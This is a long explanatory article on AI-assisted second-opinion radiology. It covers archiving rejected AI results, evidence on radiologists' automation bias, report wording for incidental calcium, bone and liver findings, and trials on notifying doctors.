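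According to the FDA summary for HealthCCSng, the software works in parallel with the usual workflow, and the clinician makes the final diagnosis "after reviewing the scan independently of the software". The clearance also excludes using the results on their own for clinical decisions. A service whose physicians only glance at the score would not meet this description, even though it could truthfully claim that a physician had approved every result.

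The wording doesn't specify whether the physician reads the scan before seeing the AI score. A physician who sees the score first may find it hard to ignore while reading the scan. On a second-opinion platform, the radiologist has to read the whole scan anyway, so doing that before looking at the AI results adds little work. Patients can ask the service whether its radiologists work in this order and whether they check the marked images before signing, because a signature alone doesn't show either.

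### Keeping rejected outputs out of the archive

A rejected AI result can still cause harm if it stays in the image archive. If the picture of the woman's supposedly fractured T8 remains with her scan, a doctor who opens it next year may treat her for a fracture she never had.

IHE (Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise), an organisation that develops rules for exchanging medical data, has published a way to prevent this for trial use. Under IHE's *AI Result Assessment for Imaging (AIRA)* (2025), the radiologist can accept, modify or reject a result, add one that the software missed, or record that an assessment was impossible. The system then does up to three things:

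- It creates a new file with only the accepted, modified and added results, to replace the original.
- It creates a separate record of each decision, the person responsible and the basis for the assessment, such as review by one person or several.
- It sends the archive a rejection note, which hides the original from ordinary clinical searches. Authorised staff can still retrieve it for quality checks.

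A new file with the woman's calcium score as 48 would replace the one with 130. If the T8 finding was the only result in its file, her spine result would disappear from clinical view without a replacement. The liver result would stay available.

This works best when the software returns structured data, in which each result has its own identifier. HealthCCSng can return its result as a DICOM Secondary Capture, which is essentially a picture. Under the IHE rules, a radiologist can only accept or reject a picture or PDF as a whole. To remove the valve spot, the radiologist has to reject the whole picture, including the other three spots, and put the corrected score in a new image or in the signed report. *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 review, notes that some image viewers still don't support structured AI results and that some systems rely on pictures instead.

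A simpler solution is to keep AI outputs out of the archive until the radiologist has reviewed them. *State of the AI* describes an in-house viewer called ROCKET, in which radiologists accept an output, reject it or send it to imaging specialists for correction. Accepted outputs go to the archive labelled as AI-generated.

Holding AI outputs back suits a second-opinion service because copies can spread quickly. The same result may be on the AI platform, in the service's archive, in the patient's account and at a hospital. A rejection note sent to one archive does not remove copies elsewhere. A wrong score also counts as a successful analysis on the list that HealthCCSng can give other clinicians, so the service has to make sure its rejection reaches that list too.

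The service should keep rejected outputs in a separate store with restricted access, because they show where the software fails. The IHE codes record the decision but not the reason for it, so the service needs its own short list of reasons, such as "valve calcium", "normal wedging" or "wrong contrast phase".

Developers need to be careful if they use these records to improve the software. 5C Network says it feeds every correction a radiologist makes back into its models. IHE cautions that such assessments are of limited use for retraining without additional processes, because its rules don't ensure that the radiologist's decision was correct. If a hurried radiologist rejects a real fracture, the software may learn to miss similar fractures.

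Later revisions can also make it unclear who checked each result. Under the IHE rules, the latest reviewer's name replaces the previous one for everything in the new file. A second radiologist who corrects only the label of one vertebra is therefore recorded as the reviewer of all the other results in that file, and should check those too before saving it.

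## How well radiologists catch the software's errors

A physician's approval makes an AI finding more trustworthy only if the physician rejects many of the false findings and few of the true ones. Suppose a service runs a tool on scans from 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease it looks for. If the tool's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, it flags 90 of the 100 patients with the disease and 90 of the 900 without it. Its positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are true, is therefore 50%.

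A strict radiologist might reject 80% of the software's false findings and 5% of its true ones. A lenient radiologist might reject 10% of the false findings and 1% of the true ones.

| | True findings left | False findings left | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before review | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| After the lenient review | 89 | 81 | 52% |
| After the strict review | 85–86 | 18 | 83% |

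The lenient review barely improves on the software alone.

The result also depends on how common the disease is. If only 20 of the 1,000 patients have it, the software produces 18 true findings and 98 false ones. The strict review leaves about 17 true and 20 false findings, so more than half are still wrong. *Diagnostic Excellence, Imaging Stewardship, and Re-establishing the Value Proposition in Radiology* criticises opportunistic screening for this reason, because it covers anyone who happens to have a scan, including many people at low risk.

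Real tools differ widely in how many of their alerts are false. In the British study *A real-world evaluation of the diagnostic accuracy of radiologists*, software compared chest CTs with their signed reports and flagged possible omissions. Senior radiologists confirmed 29 of 63 alerts for emphysema (46.0%) but only 10 of 109 for lung nodules (9.2%). If the strict radiologist from the example reviewed these alerts, about 80% of the accepted emphysema alerts would be true, but only 32% of the accepted nodule alerts.

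Reviewing the AI findings can't help the 10 patients in the first example whose disease the software missed. The radiologist will find their disease only by also reading the scan unaided, and even then may overlook something nobody asked about. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan, and about 83% of the radiologists didn't notice it. An unaided reading therefore works best if the radiologist deliberately looks at the coronary arteries, spine and liver.

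### Experiments with wrong AI results

The most direct way to measure automation bias is to show radiologists AI results that the researchers know are wrong. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, asked six radiologists to read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, at least a month apart, and decide whether each patient needed a follow-up CT. Half of the patients had lung cancer.

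In the first session, the radiologists worked alone. In the other three, they saw results that supposedly came from new AI programs. The researchers had made up these results, which included eight false alarms and four cancers labelled "normal". They excluded one radiologist who didn't fully believe the cover story, leaving five.

Without AI, the radiologists failed to recommend a CT in 2.7% of readings of the four mislabelled cancers. With the wrong AI results, this rose to between 20.7% and 33.0%, depending on the session. The radiologists also rejected only 14% to 20% of the false alarms, a rate closer to that of the lenient reviewer in the example than to that of the strict one.

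However, these eight X-rays were difficult, since the radiologists wrongly recommended a CT in about half the readings even without AI. The percentages are also imprecise because five radiologists reading four cancers gives only 20 readings per session.

In sessions where the radiologists believed that the AI result would stay in the patient's file, they accepted 86.0% of the false alarms, compared with 80.5% when they believed it would be deleted. A service that keeps a record of rejected outputs should therefore make sure that radiologists don't expect to be blamed for disagreeing with the software.

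In another session, a box marked the suspicious area on each X-ray that the AI had called abnormal. The radiologists missed fewer of the four cancers that the AI had labelled normal (20.7%, compared with 33.0% without boxes), even though those X-rays had no box. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved the radiologists effort, leaving them more attention for the other images. But this session always came last, so practice may also have helped.

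In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) tested how radiologists handled real errors made by a commercial tool. Nine radiologists read 20 magnetic resonance scans of the brain's arteries, with and without the software. In ten of the scans, the software raised at least one false alarm, usually by flagging a harmless loop or a normal widening where a vessel branches off. In the table, a reading of these brain scans is correct if the radiologist rated an aneurysm at the flagged spot as certainly absent.

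| Study and readers | AI error | Correct without AI | Correct with wrong AI result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein and colleagues, 5 radiologists | False alarm | 48.6% | 14.0–19.5% |
| Bernstein and colleagues, 5 radiologists | Missed cancer | 97.3% | 67.0–79.3% |
| Kim and colleagues, 3 inexperienced readers | False alarm | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Kim and colleagues, 3 moderately experienced readers | False alarm | 60.0% | 46.7% |
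| Kim and colleagues, 3 very experienced readers | False alarm | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The false alarms strongly affected the inexperienced readers, trainees with no more than a year in brain imaging. The trainees recommended a follow-up scan for 21 of these findings with AI and for 9 without it. The software also helped them find every real aneurysm, compared with only 69% without it. The very experienced readers, all specialists in brain imaging, were no more suspicious of the flagged spots when they used AI.

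*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which experience gave radiologists less protection against wrong suggestions. Twenty-seven radiologists saw a suggested BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

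Those figures compare wrong suggestions with correct ones, so part of the fall may come from losing the help of a correct suggestion. An error rate of 30% is also higher than a hospital would accept from a real tool, though radiologists who see errors less often might be even less alert to them.

When a reader agrees with a wrong AI result, the cause may be a difficult image that misled both the software and the reader, rather than automation bias. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung tissue with and without AI. Of 5,264 diagnoses with AI, the software was wrong in 120, and the pathologists gave the same wrong answer in 93 of these. In 81 of the 93, the same pathologist had also been wrong without AI. In the other 12, a correct diagnosis became incorrect with AI. Across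 the trial, 477 diagnoses changed from wrong to right with AI.

The order of reading may matter too. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted X-rays on their own, then saw the AI feedback and could change their minds. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, or by 9.6 points among students. These losses were smaller than in the other experiments, which is consistent with the advice to read the scan unaided first, but the readers and images also differed.

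A wrong first report may have a similar effect. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment in which Gaube and colleagues gave readers advice written by people, some of it labelled as coming from AI. Inaccurate advice made readers less accurate whichever label it carried. So if a radiologist has already seen the first report, hiding the AI output until after the unaided reading makes that reading only partly independent.

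### Five years of AI in one hospital system

Experiments can't show what happens once radiologists have used the same software for years. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed the introduction of a tool for detecting pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung arteries) at eight sites of an American academic health system. The data cover 389 radiologists and 117,063 scans, about 63,000 of them from after the introduction.

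The radiologists agreed with the software in 97% of cases where it found no clot and 84% of cases where it flagged one. Only about one scan in ten showed a clot, so most negative results were easy to agree with, and the difference doesn't necessarily mean that the radiologists trusted negative results more.

The radiologists rejected nearly 30% of the software's positive results during the first year and about 12% by the second, after which the rate roughly stabilised. The researchers' two main explanations are that the radiologists may have learned from what happened to flagged patients that the software was usually right, or that they may have begun to accept its results with less checking, which would be automation bias. The researchers also mention pressure to agree with the AI to avoid liability for a missed clot.

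A fall in the overall rejection rate could come from either learning or automation bias. The table uses invented numbers to show how each could produce the fall from 30 rejections to 12, assuming that 85 of every 100 flags are correct and 15 are false.

| | Real clots rejected | False flags rejected | False flags accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 16 | 14 | 1 |
| Second year, if radiologists learned | 0 | 12 | 3 |
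| Second year, if they checked less | 8 | 4 | 11 |

To find out whether the radiologists had learned or had developed automation bias, specialists would have to reread a random sample of flagged scans from both years without seeing the AI result or the original report. If the radiologists had learned, they would have stopped rejecting real clots but would still reject most false flags. If automation bias was the cause, they would accept many more false flags. The researchers would also need to rule out other causes, such as staff changes or improvements to the software's display, which the developer updated during the study.

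Repeat scans can't show whether radiologists were right to reject the software's flags. Only 1,375 of 35,896 patients (3.8%) had another scan within 30 days. Among patients who returned after a radiologist had rejected a flag, the radiologist and the software both found a clot on the second scan in 30.8% of cases and both found none in 65.4%. These percentages would fit a group as small as 26 patients. A clot on the second scan could also be new, and an old clot could have dissolved by then.

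Some evidence on missed disease is encouraging. In 1.6% of all scans, radiologists diagnosed a clot that the software hadn't flagged, and in another 8.9%, both found one. The software had therefore not flagged about 15% of the clots that radiologists diagnosed. Nobody independently confirmed these diagnoses, but the radiologists were clearly not just repeating the AI result.

The radiologists were also looking for a clot, because a doctor had ordered each scan to check for one. The study excluded clots found by chance, and Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to such clots. Coronary calcium on a scan for a cough is more like a chance finding, so a radiologist might not search for it as carefully if the software finds none.

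The radiologists also differed greatly, with some rejecting half of the flagged clots and others accepting nearly all of them. Part of this variation is probably chance, because the median radiologist read only 5.4 of these scans a month and would have seen about seven flags a year. Even so, the average for a hospital or service is a poor guide to the particular radiologist who reviews a patient's scan.

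The researchers also recorded how often radiologists moved the cursor over the key image behind an alert, a rough sign of checking. Radiologists who did this for about 26% of alerts agreed with the software most often, in 91% of flagged cases. Those who did it for 8% of alerts and those who did it for 45% both agreed in about 81% of cases. The researchers suggest that the 8% group relied on their own reading, while the 45% group examined the AI evidence and found reasons to reject it.

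### When the radiologist overrules the software on most scans

Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy (2026) found far more disagreement in *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, which compared the outputs of an FDA-cleared tool with the signed reports for 650 consecutive non-contrast scans. Eighteen thoracic radiologists had written the reports with access to the AI outputs. The software and the report agreed fully in 104 cases (16%) and differed in 546 (84%).

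An experienced thoracic radiologist then reviewed the 546 discrepancies and agreed with the original report in all but two. The radiologists seem to have overruled the software hundreds of times and almost always been right, which would be the opposite of automation bias.

But the 84% figure includes small disagreements, such as over the size of a harmless nodule. The researchers classified 340 cases as more serious because they involved an "actionable" nodule, which for solid nodules generally meant one at least 6 mm across. Yet two of their examples of missed actionable nodules measured only 4 mm and 2 mm, so the number of serious errors may be lower than 340.

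The adjudicator also saw both the AI output and the original report, and may have been inclined to trust a colleague. A fairer test would have used several radiologists who didn't know which result came from the software. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) shows that the choice of reference can change the conclusion of such a study. In it, 51 high-school students looked for arthritis on 50 knee X-rays. AI assistance raised their accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%, measured against the labels in a public image collection. A panel of one radiologist and two trainees then regraded the images and found 23 of the 50 too uncertain to classify. On the other 27, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. The panel members often disagreed with one another, so their grades aren't a definitive reference either.

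The 104 scans on which the software and the report agreed would be more useful for studying automation bias than the 546 on which they differed. If a radiologist had accepted a false nodule, or missed a real one because the software hadn't marked it, the software and the report would agree and the case would not reach the adjudicator. The researchers acknowledge that access to the AI outputs may have increased agreement.

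It is also unclear whether the radiologists checked and rejected each wrong output or found the tool so unreliable that they stopped looking at it. Sodhi-Kalra and colleagues think that many of them probably didn't rely on it. In that case, the software's errors wouldn't harm patients, but its correct findings wouldn't help them either.

### A remote radiologist who screens the alerts

The study closest to remote review concerns chest X-rays. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024) tested a commercial service on 25,104 X-rays from two Dutch hospitals that already had signed reports. The software compared each image with its report and flagged possible omissions. A radiologist employed by the software's vendor screened the alerts on a web platform, and the hospitals' radiologists checked the alerts that passed this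 screening.

| Stage | X-rays | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Analysed by the software | 25,104 | |
| Flagged as possible omissions | 5,289 | 21.1% |
| Kept by the vendor's radiologist | 47 | 0.9% |
| Confirmed by the hospitals | 35 | 74.5% |

Fewer than 1% of the original alerts led to a confirmed omission, compared with three-quarters of the alerts that the remote radiologist kept. The screening spared the hospitals more than 5,200 alerts. The confirmed omissions were 25 lung nodules, six collapsed lungs and four areas of dense lung tissue.

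The remote radiologist spent an average of about three seconds on each alert because, according to Topff and colleagues, most were immediately recognisable as false. In some cases, the report had mentioned the abnormality in general terms, such as "known extensive disease", and the software had not linked the phrase to the abnormality.

The study shows that the remote radiologist rejected nearly all the false findings. However, nobody checked the 5,242 alerts that the radiologist dismissed, so the study can't show how many of them were real omissions. A second radiologist could have estimated this by reviewing a random sample of, say, 500 dismissed alerts.

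Earlier scans would also have helped the vendor's remote radiologist, who had no access to them. The hospitals rejected 12 of the 47 alerts that the radiologist had kept, three of them because the finding was already known and hadn't changed. An online second-opinion service also lacks earlier scans when a patient uploads only the latest one.

### Faster reading

Several studies measure how much time AI saves, which is easier to record than whether radiologists catch its mistakes. AuntMinnie's *AI cuts chest CT reporting time* describes a study of 39,323 chest CTs at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, published in *Radiology* in September 2026. The researchers compared the year before the hospital introduced a lung-nodule tool with the year after. The median reporting time fell from 21.3 to 18.2 minutes (14.6%), but rose by 7.1% for emergency scans.

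In *Study* (Hall, 2026), thoracic radiologists became 25% faster with the software, but general radiologists became only 2.6% faster. Hall suggests that familiarity with the software and how it fits into the workflow may explain the difference.

The study measured reading time but did not evaluate accuracy. Radiologists can save time because the software has already measured a nodule correctly or because they have stopped checking its measurements. The recorded times also ran from when a radiologist opened the scan until the report was final, so they included phone calls and other interruptions.

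With AI, the inexperienced readers in the aneurysm experiment took 164 seconds per scan instead of 228, but they also became more suspicious of harmless vessels. The very experienced readers also got faster, from 154 to 118 seconds, and the AI's false alarms did not sway them. A service that measured only reading time would have seen a similar improvement in both groups.

Time pressure may make the problem worse. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes an online experiment in which pathology experts relied more on AI suggestions when they had less time. Professional experience seemed to reduce this reliance. If a service uses the time saved by AI to give each radiologist more scans, its radiologists may check the AI's findings less thoroughly.

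Patient outcomes are a better measure than speed, but can be too crude to detect a change in review quality. In the pulmonary embolism study, death rates after 30 days, 90 days and one year stayed roughly the same after AI was introduced. This suggests that AI did not cause large harms, but radiologists could still have accepted more false clot findings, because a patient who takes an unnecessary blood thinner usually survives.

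### What carries over to calcium, bone and liver

None of these studies tests how well radiologists review AI measurements of coronary calcium, bone density or liver density. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for ultrasound staff, draws its controlled evidence on automation bias from mammography, chest X-rays and pathology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the display and how accountable people are for their decisions. The percentages from the experiments therefore can't simply be applied to HealthCCSng, HealthOST or HealthFLD.

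The results probably apply best to errors that a radiologist can recognise by eye. For example, the software may flag a vertebra because of normal wedging, or count valve calcium as coronary calcium. These errors are similar to flagging a harmless vessel loop as an aneurysm, and the aneurysm study suggests that a specialist in the relevant part of the body will be less likely than a newcomer to be misled by them.

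In the Toronto study of HealthOST and the study of vertebral fractures in cancer patients, experts rejected fractures that the software had wrongly flagged. But those experts were evaluating the software and knew that its errors mattered. Their rejection rates measure how much correction the tools need, and a radiologist with a full worklist may correct fewer errors.

An incorrect calcium score of zero resembles the false "normal" results in the chest X-ray experiment, in which radiologists overlooked cancers that they had nearly always acted on when working alone. Small plaques may be even easier to overlook. Reading the scan before opening the score should help, except when the plaque is too blurred to see.

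The evidence is weakest for liver and bone density, because participants in most of these experiments gave a diagnosis, a category or a yes-or-no decision rather than a measurement. Remeasuring helps, but a radiologist who has already seen the software's number may stop at the first region that gives a similar value. Psychologists call this anchoring, and *Stuck on Suggestions* found it among the pathology experts as well.

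Researchers could quite easily test how well radiologists catch the software's errors. They could give radiologists the same liver scans twice, several weeks apart, once with the correct density and once with a value 15 HU too high. They could then record how many radiologists measured the liver themselves and how far those measurements moved towards the false value. A similar test could add valve calcium to a coronary score or remove the software's marks from a real plaque.

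None of these studies directly tests the kind of remote second opinion patients buy online. The Dutch X-ray study involved a remote radiologist, but that person worked for the software's vendor and only had to decide whether a report had omitted something important, without approving measurements or signing a new report.

Radiologists on such a platform should review AI results better than those in the studies did, because the work isn't urgent and there are few AI results to review. The fixed fee per reading could make their review worse, because a careful review earns them no more than a quick one.

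## Writing the report and arranging follow-up

After the review, the 66-year-old woman with the cough has a calcium score of 48 instead of 130, no spinal fractures and a liver density of 37 HU. In the report, the radiologist now has to explain to her what these results mean and tell her doctor, who may never have heard of the service, what to do about them.

### What goes into the report

The patient sent in the scan because of her cough, so the report should address the cough first and then the AI results. The main entries might look like this.

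| Entry | What the radiologist might write |
|---|---|
| Answer to the patient's question | The lungs look normal. The scan does not explain the cough. |
| Differences from the first report | I agree about the lungs. The first radiologist did not comment on the coronary arteries or the liver. |
| Coronary calcium | Score 48 (low). I corrected the software's score of 130, which included calcium on the aortic valve. |
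| Spine | No fracture. T7 to T9 are slightly wedged, as they were five years ago. |
| Liver | Density 37 HU without contrast agent, which is low. I measured this myself. |
| Analyses that did not run | Bone density. The scan shows only three of the vertebrae that the software can use, and it needs four. |
| Who should act | Your family doctor, at a routine appointment in the next two months. |

In the section on differences from the first report, the radiologist should separate omissions from disagreements. Here the first radiologist omitted the arteries and liver. If the two radiologists disagree about a lung nodule, the patient also needs to know how sure the second one is and what would resolve the disagreement, such as another scan in three months.

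The software's fracture finding was wrong, so it doesn't belong among the report's findings. The wedging is still worth describing, because another radiologist or program may later wrongly label it a fracture.

Radiology reports usually end with a short summary called the impression, which may be the only part a busy doctor reads. *Reporting the Presence of Coronary Artery Calcium in the Final Impression* (Fisher, Vandehei and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 5,043 non-gated chest CTs, of which 63% showed coronary calcium. Appropriate statin use was higher when the radiologist had mentioned the calcium in the impression. The study was retrospective, so part of the difference may come from radiologists highlighting the worst cases, but moving one sentence to the impression adds little work.

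### Wording that fits the evidence

The table gives sample wordings for three results. The calcium and liver results are the woman's. The bone result is from the 78-year-old man, whose abdominal CT was suitable only for the bone tool. Suppose his reading is 90 HU and the service highlights anything below 100 HU.

| Result | Suggested wording | Wording that overstates it |
|---|---|---|
| Calcium score 48, non-gated scan | "Mild coronary artery calcification, a sign of coronary artery disease. This type of scan can understate the amount. Please have your risk of heart attack and stroke assessed." | "Narrowed coronary arteries. You need an angiogram." |
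| Spongy bone at 90 HU | "Bone density appears low on this scan, which was not designed to measure it. A bone density scan (DXA) can show whether you have osteoporosis." | "Osteoporosis. Start treatment." |
| Liver at 37 HU, no contrast agent | "Low liver density, which suggests a fatty liver. The scan does not show the cause or whether the liver is scarred. Blood tests are the next step." | "Fatty liver disease with liver damage." |

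The overstated calcium wording confuses plaque with narrowing. A calcium score measures calcified plaque, and an artery can contain a lot of it and still let blood through freely. *Reporting incidental coronary, aortic valve and cardiac calcification* (Williams, Abbas and colleagues, 2020), a British consensus statement with model wording for reports, makes the same distinction. But it accepts "coronary artery disease" as a description of what calcium indicates, so the suggested wording isn't too strong.

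The man's bone reading could easily differ from a radiologist's measurement by 20 HU, and contrast agent can raise the reading slightly. Liver density is a good indicator of fat but shows almost nothing about scarring, which matters more for the patient's prognosis.

Wording can understate a result too. Williams and colleagues advise against calling calcium "normal for age", because in every age group the risk of heart attacks and strokes rises with the amount of calcium. They also advise against ignoring calcium just because a patient has cancer.

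Category names can mislead a doctor who uses another scale. By default, HealthCCSng labels a score of 350 "medium" because its high category starts at 400, but the high-risk category in the British statement starts at 300. The radiologist should therefore give the score and the category's limits along with its name.

### The next step for coronary calcium

The American cholesterol guideline published in March 2026, *Guideline on the Management of Dyslipidemia* (Blumenthal, Morris and colleagues, 2026), recommends that doctors take incidental calcium on a non-cardiac CT into account when they decide about cholesterol-lowering drugs, whether a radiologist or validated AI software identified it. The recommendation is of the strongest class, but Guideline Central's pocket version, *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle (free trial)* (2026), lists the supporting evidence as non-randomised.

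The doctor usually starts with PREVENT, equations that use age, blood pressure, cholesterol and other factors to estimate the ten-year risk of a heart attack, stroke or similar event. Under the guideline, a risk below 3% is low, 3% to under 5% is borderline, 5% to under 10% is intermediate, and 10% or more is high. The equations are meant for people without known plaque, so for this woman the result is only a starting point.

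The amount of calcium affects her statin dose. Under the guideline, a moderate-intensity statin is reasonable for mild incidental calcium, with the aim of lowering LDL ("bad") cholesterol by 30% to 49% and to below 100 mg/dL. For moderate to severe calcium, a high-intensity statin is reasonable, with the aim of lowering LDL by at least 50% and to below 70 mg/dL.

The radiologist's correction matters for her treatment because the software's original score of 130 included calcium on a valve and could have led a doctor to conclude that she needed the stronger drug regimen. Her corrected score of 48 means she has mild calcium. In a woman of 45, however, the same score would be unusually high, and the guideline recommends more intensive treatment from the 75th percentile upwards.

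Most people with incidental calcium and no symptoms don't need more heart scans. Williams and colleagues found no evidence to support stress tests, CT angiography or invasive angiography in this group. However, *Coronary Artery Calcification on Non-Cardiac Gated CT Thorax Scans*, a single-hospital study, suggests that future protocols could send selected inpatients with moderate or severe calcium for CT angiography, in case a narrowed artery needs treatment. Hospital inpatients are sicker than most people who upload an old scan, so this is a weak reason for an online service to recommend angiography. Someone with chest pain on exertion needs the usual assessment, whatever their calcium score.

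The report should also mention the woman's aortic valve calcium. Williams and colleagues suggest considering a heart ultrasound when this calcium is moderate or severe. The usual threshold for severe narrowing in women is a valve calcium score of 1,274, and hers was 82. A brief mention is enough unless she has breathlessness, a heart murmur or a valve with two flaps instead of three, which can narrow even with little calcium.

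### The next step for bone and liver

A low bone reading on CT normally leads to a DXA scan. A T-score of −2.5 or lower on this scan indicates osteoporosis, according to *Artificial intelligence for opportunistic screening of osteoporosis across multiple imaging modalities*, a systematic review from July 2026. The doctor can enter the result in a calculator such as FRAX to estimate the ten-year risk of a fracture. Blood tests can reveal a treatable cause, such as an overactive thyroid or a lack of vitamin D.

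A patient with a confirmed vertebral fracture may have osteoporosis even if the DXA result is above −2.5, provided the fracture did not follow a serious accident and the doctor has ruled out a tumour. Chi, Shih and Chen (2026), in *Osteoporosis*, treat such fractures as sentinel events, early warnings that should influence both the diagnosis and the choice of drug. *Clinical Validation of Commercial AI Software* gives an estimate that the risk of another fracture can be up to five times higher in the two years after a first osteoporotic one, and notes that up to two-thirds of vertebral compression fractures are first found by chance on imaging. A recent fracture therefore needs a doctor's appointment within weeks, while a low density reading can wait for the next routine one.

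For a low liver density, the doctor first has to find out whether the liver is scarred. European and American liver guidelines start with FIB-4, a score calculated from age and three ordinary blood values:

FIB-4 = (age × AST) / (platelets × √ALT)

AST and ALT are liver enzymes measured in units per litre, and platelets are measured in billions per litre. If the woman has an AST of 30, an ALT of 36 and a platelet count of 220, her score is (66 × 30) / (220 × 6) = 1.5. Advanced scarring is unlikely when the score is below 1.3. The formula includes age, so scores rise even in healthy older people, and doctors commonly use a limit of 2.0 from the age of 65. Her score is reassuring by that limit, and the doctor can repeat it in a few years. A higher score would usually lead to elastography, an ultrasound-like test of liver stiffness.

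The doctor also asks about alcohol and medicines, and checks weight, blood pressure, blood sugar and blood fats. Fatty liver often occurs with diabetes and heart disease, and one blood sample can provide most of the values needed for FIB-4 and the PREVENT equations. The doctor can therefore assess the woman's heart and liver findings in the same appointment.

### Whether notifying doctors changes treatment

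Two randomised trials provide fairly clear evidence on coronary calcium. *Coronary artery calcium score* (Patel and Williams, 2026) describes NOTIFY-1, in which Stanford researchers looked for calcium on old chest CTs and randomly assigned patients to notification or usual care. The trial included 173 people, none of whom had taken a statin. In the notification group, primary care doctors received a message with images of the calcium and the guideline's advice on statins, and the researchers planned to notify the patients themselves about two weeks later.

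The second trial, AI INFORM, used HealthCCSng itself and had some funding from Nanox. At Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system, researchers randomised 660 people aged 40 to 75 who had calcium on a chest CT from the previous three years. Participants either were not taking cholesterol-lowering drugs or still had LDL above 100 mg/dL despite taking them. In the notification group, doctors received an alert in the electronic record and an e-mail.

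| Trial | People | Outcome | Notified | Usual care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOTIFY-1 | 173 | Taking a statin at 6 months | 51.2% | 6.9% |
| AI INFORM | 660 | Started or increased cholesterol-lowering drugs by 6 months | 42.5% | 10.1% |
| AI INFORM | 660 | Started or increased cholesterol-lowering drugs by 12 months | 62.7% | 19.1% |

In AI INFORM, notification led about 44 more people per 100 to start or increase treatment within a year. Average LDL fell by 17 mg/dL in the notification group and by 4 mg/dL in the other group. These are single-centre results from a conference, and the wider multicentre study was still under way in July 2026 (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026).

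The effect of an AI finding depends on how it reaches the doctor. Kimmel, Kurek and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Preventive Cardiology*, compared statin prescribing at the health system Corewell before and after it built AI calcium results into its electronic records. The median time from detection to a statin prescription fell from 146 to 28 days, and the number of eligible patients with a prescription rose from 1,113 to 1,424. The study had no control group, so other changes at Corewell could explain part of the improvement. Nanox's chief medical officer is a co-author.

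All of these doctors worked in the system that sent the alert. A patient who downloads a PDF and brings it to an appointment gives the doctor the same information in a weaker form, so an online service would probably have smaller effects.

### Whether patients have fewer heart attacks or fractures

More statin prescriptions don't prove that patients had fewer heart attacks. In April 2026, Patel and Williams wrote that they knew of no published randomised trial that had measured how reporting incidental calcium affects heart attack rates.

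A rough calculation shows why AI INFORM couldn't have done so. Large statin trials suggest that lowering LDL by 39 mg/dL prevents about a fifth of heart attacks and strokes, so the 13 mg/dL difference between the groups might prevent about 8%. If each patient had a ten-year risk of 10%, the 325 people in the notification group would normally have about three events in a year, and an 8% reduction would prevent about a quarter of one event.

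AI INFORM recorded nine deaths in the notification group and two in the other group. Four of the nine and one of the two were cardiovascular. The difference in total deaths was statistically significant (p = 0.035), but the researchers compared more than a dozen outcomes, so one may well have reached significance by chance. It is also hard to see how an alert about statins would cause deaths within a year. The larger study should still report deaths carefully, and the present results do not support the claim that notification saves lives.

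NOTIFY-PICTURE, a later Stanford trial published in November 2025, tested whether real-time notification affected statin prescriptions, according to the American College of Cardiology's *ACCEL Lite* (2026). It is also too small to show whether notification reduces heart attacks. BiotechHunter's *Picture of Incidental Calcium To Understand Risk Estimate (PICTURE) Trial*, a copy of the registry record, lists 202 participants. If their ten-year risk were 10%, each group would have about ten events in that time, and a difference of two or three between the groups could easily be chance.

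A much larger Stanford trial, *NOTIFY (New Observations Taking Information From Yesterday)*, could provide an answer. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the researchers plan to enrol about 40,000 people aged 50 to 84 with moderate or severe calcium on a lung screening CT. They will compare notification with general reminders about guidelines, and count deaths, heart attacks and strokes. Even a clear benefit wouldn't show whether notification helps people with mild calcium, like the woman with the cough.

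The closest large trial so far used dedicated heart scans. In August the European Society of Cardiology (2026) reported on CorCal Outcomes, in which 5,772 people without known heart disease received advice on statins based either on a calcium score or on ordinary risk factors. Over 4.2 years, 2.7% of each group died or had a heart attack, a stroke or a procedure to open an artery.

This doesn't show that the two methods are equally good. Events were rarer than expected, and the confidence interval ranges from 29% fewer to 38% more events with calcium scoring. The risk-factor group received advice to take a statin over three times as often as the calcium group, but only 23% of those advised kept to it, compared with 62% in the calcium group. People may take a drug more reliably when a doctor can point to a problem in their own arteries.

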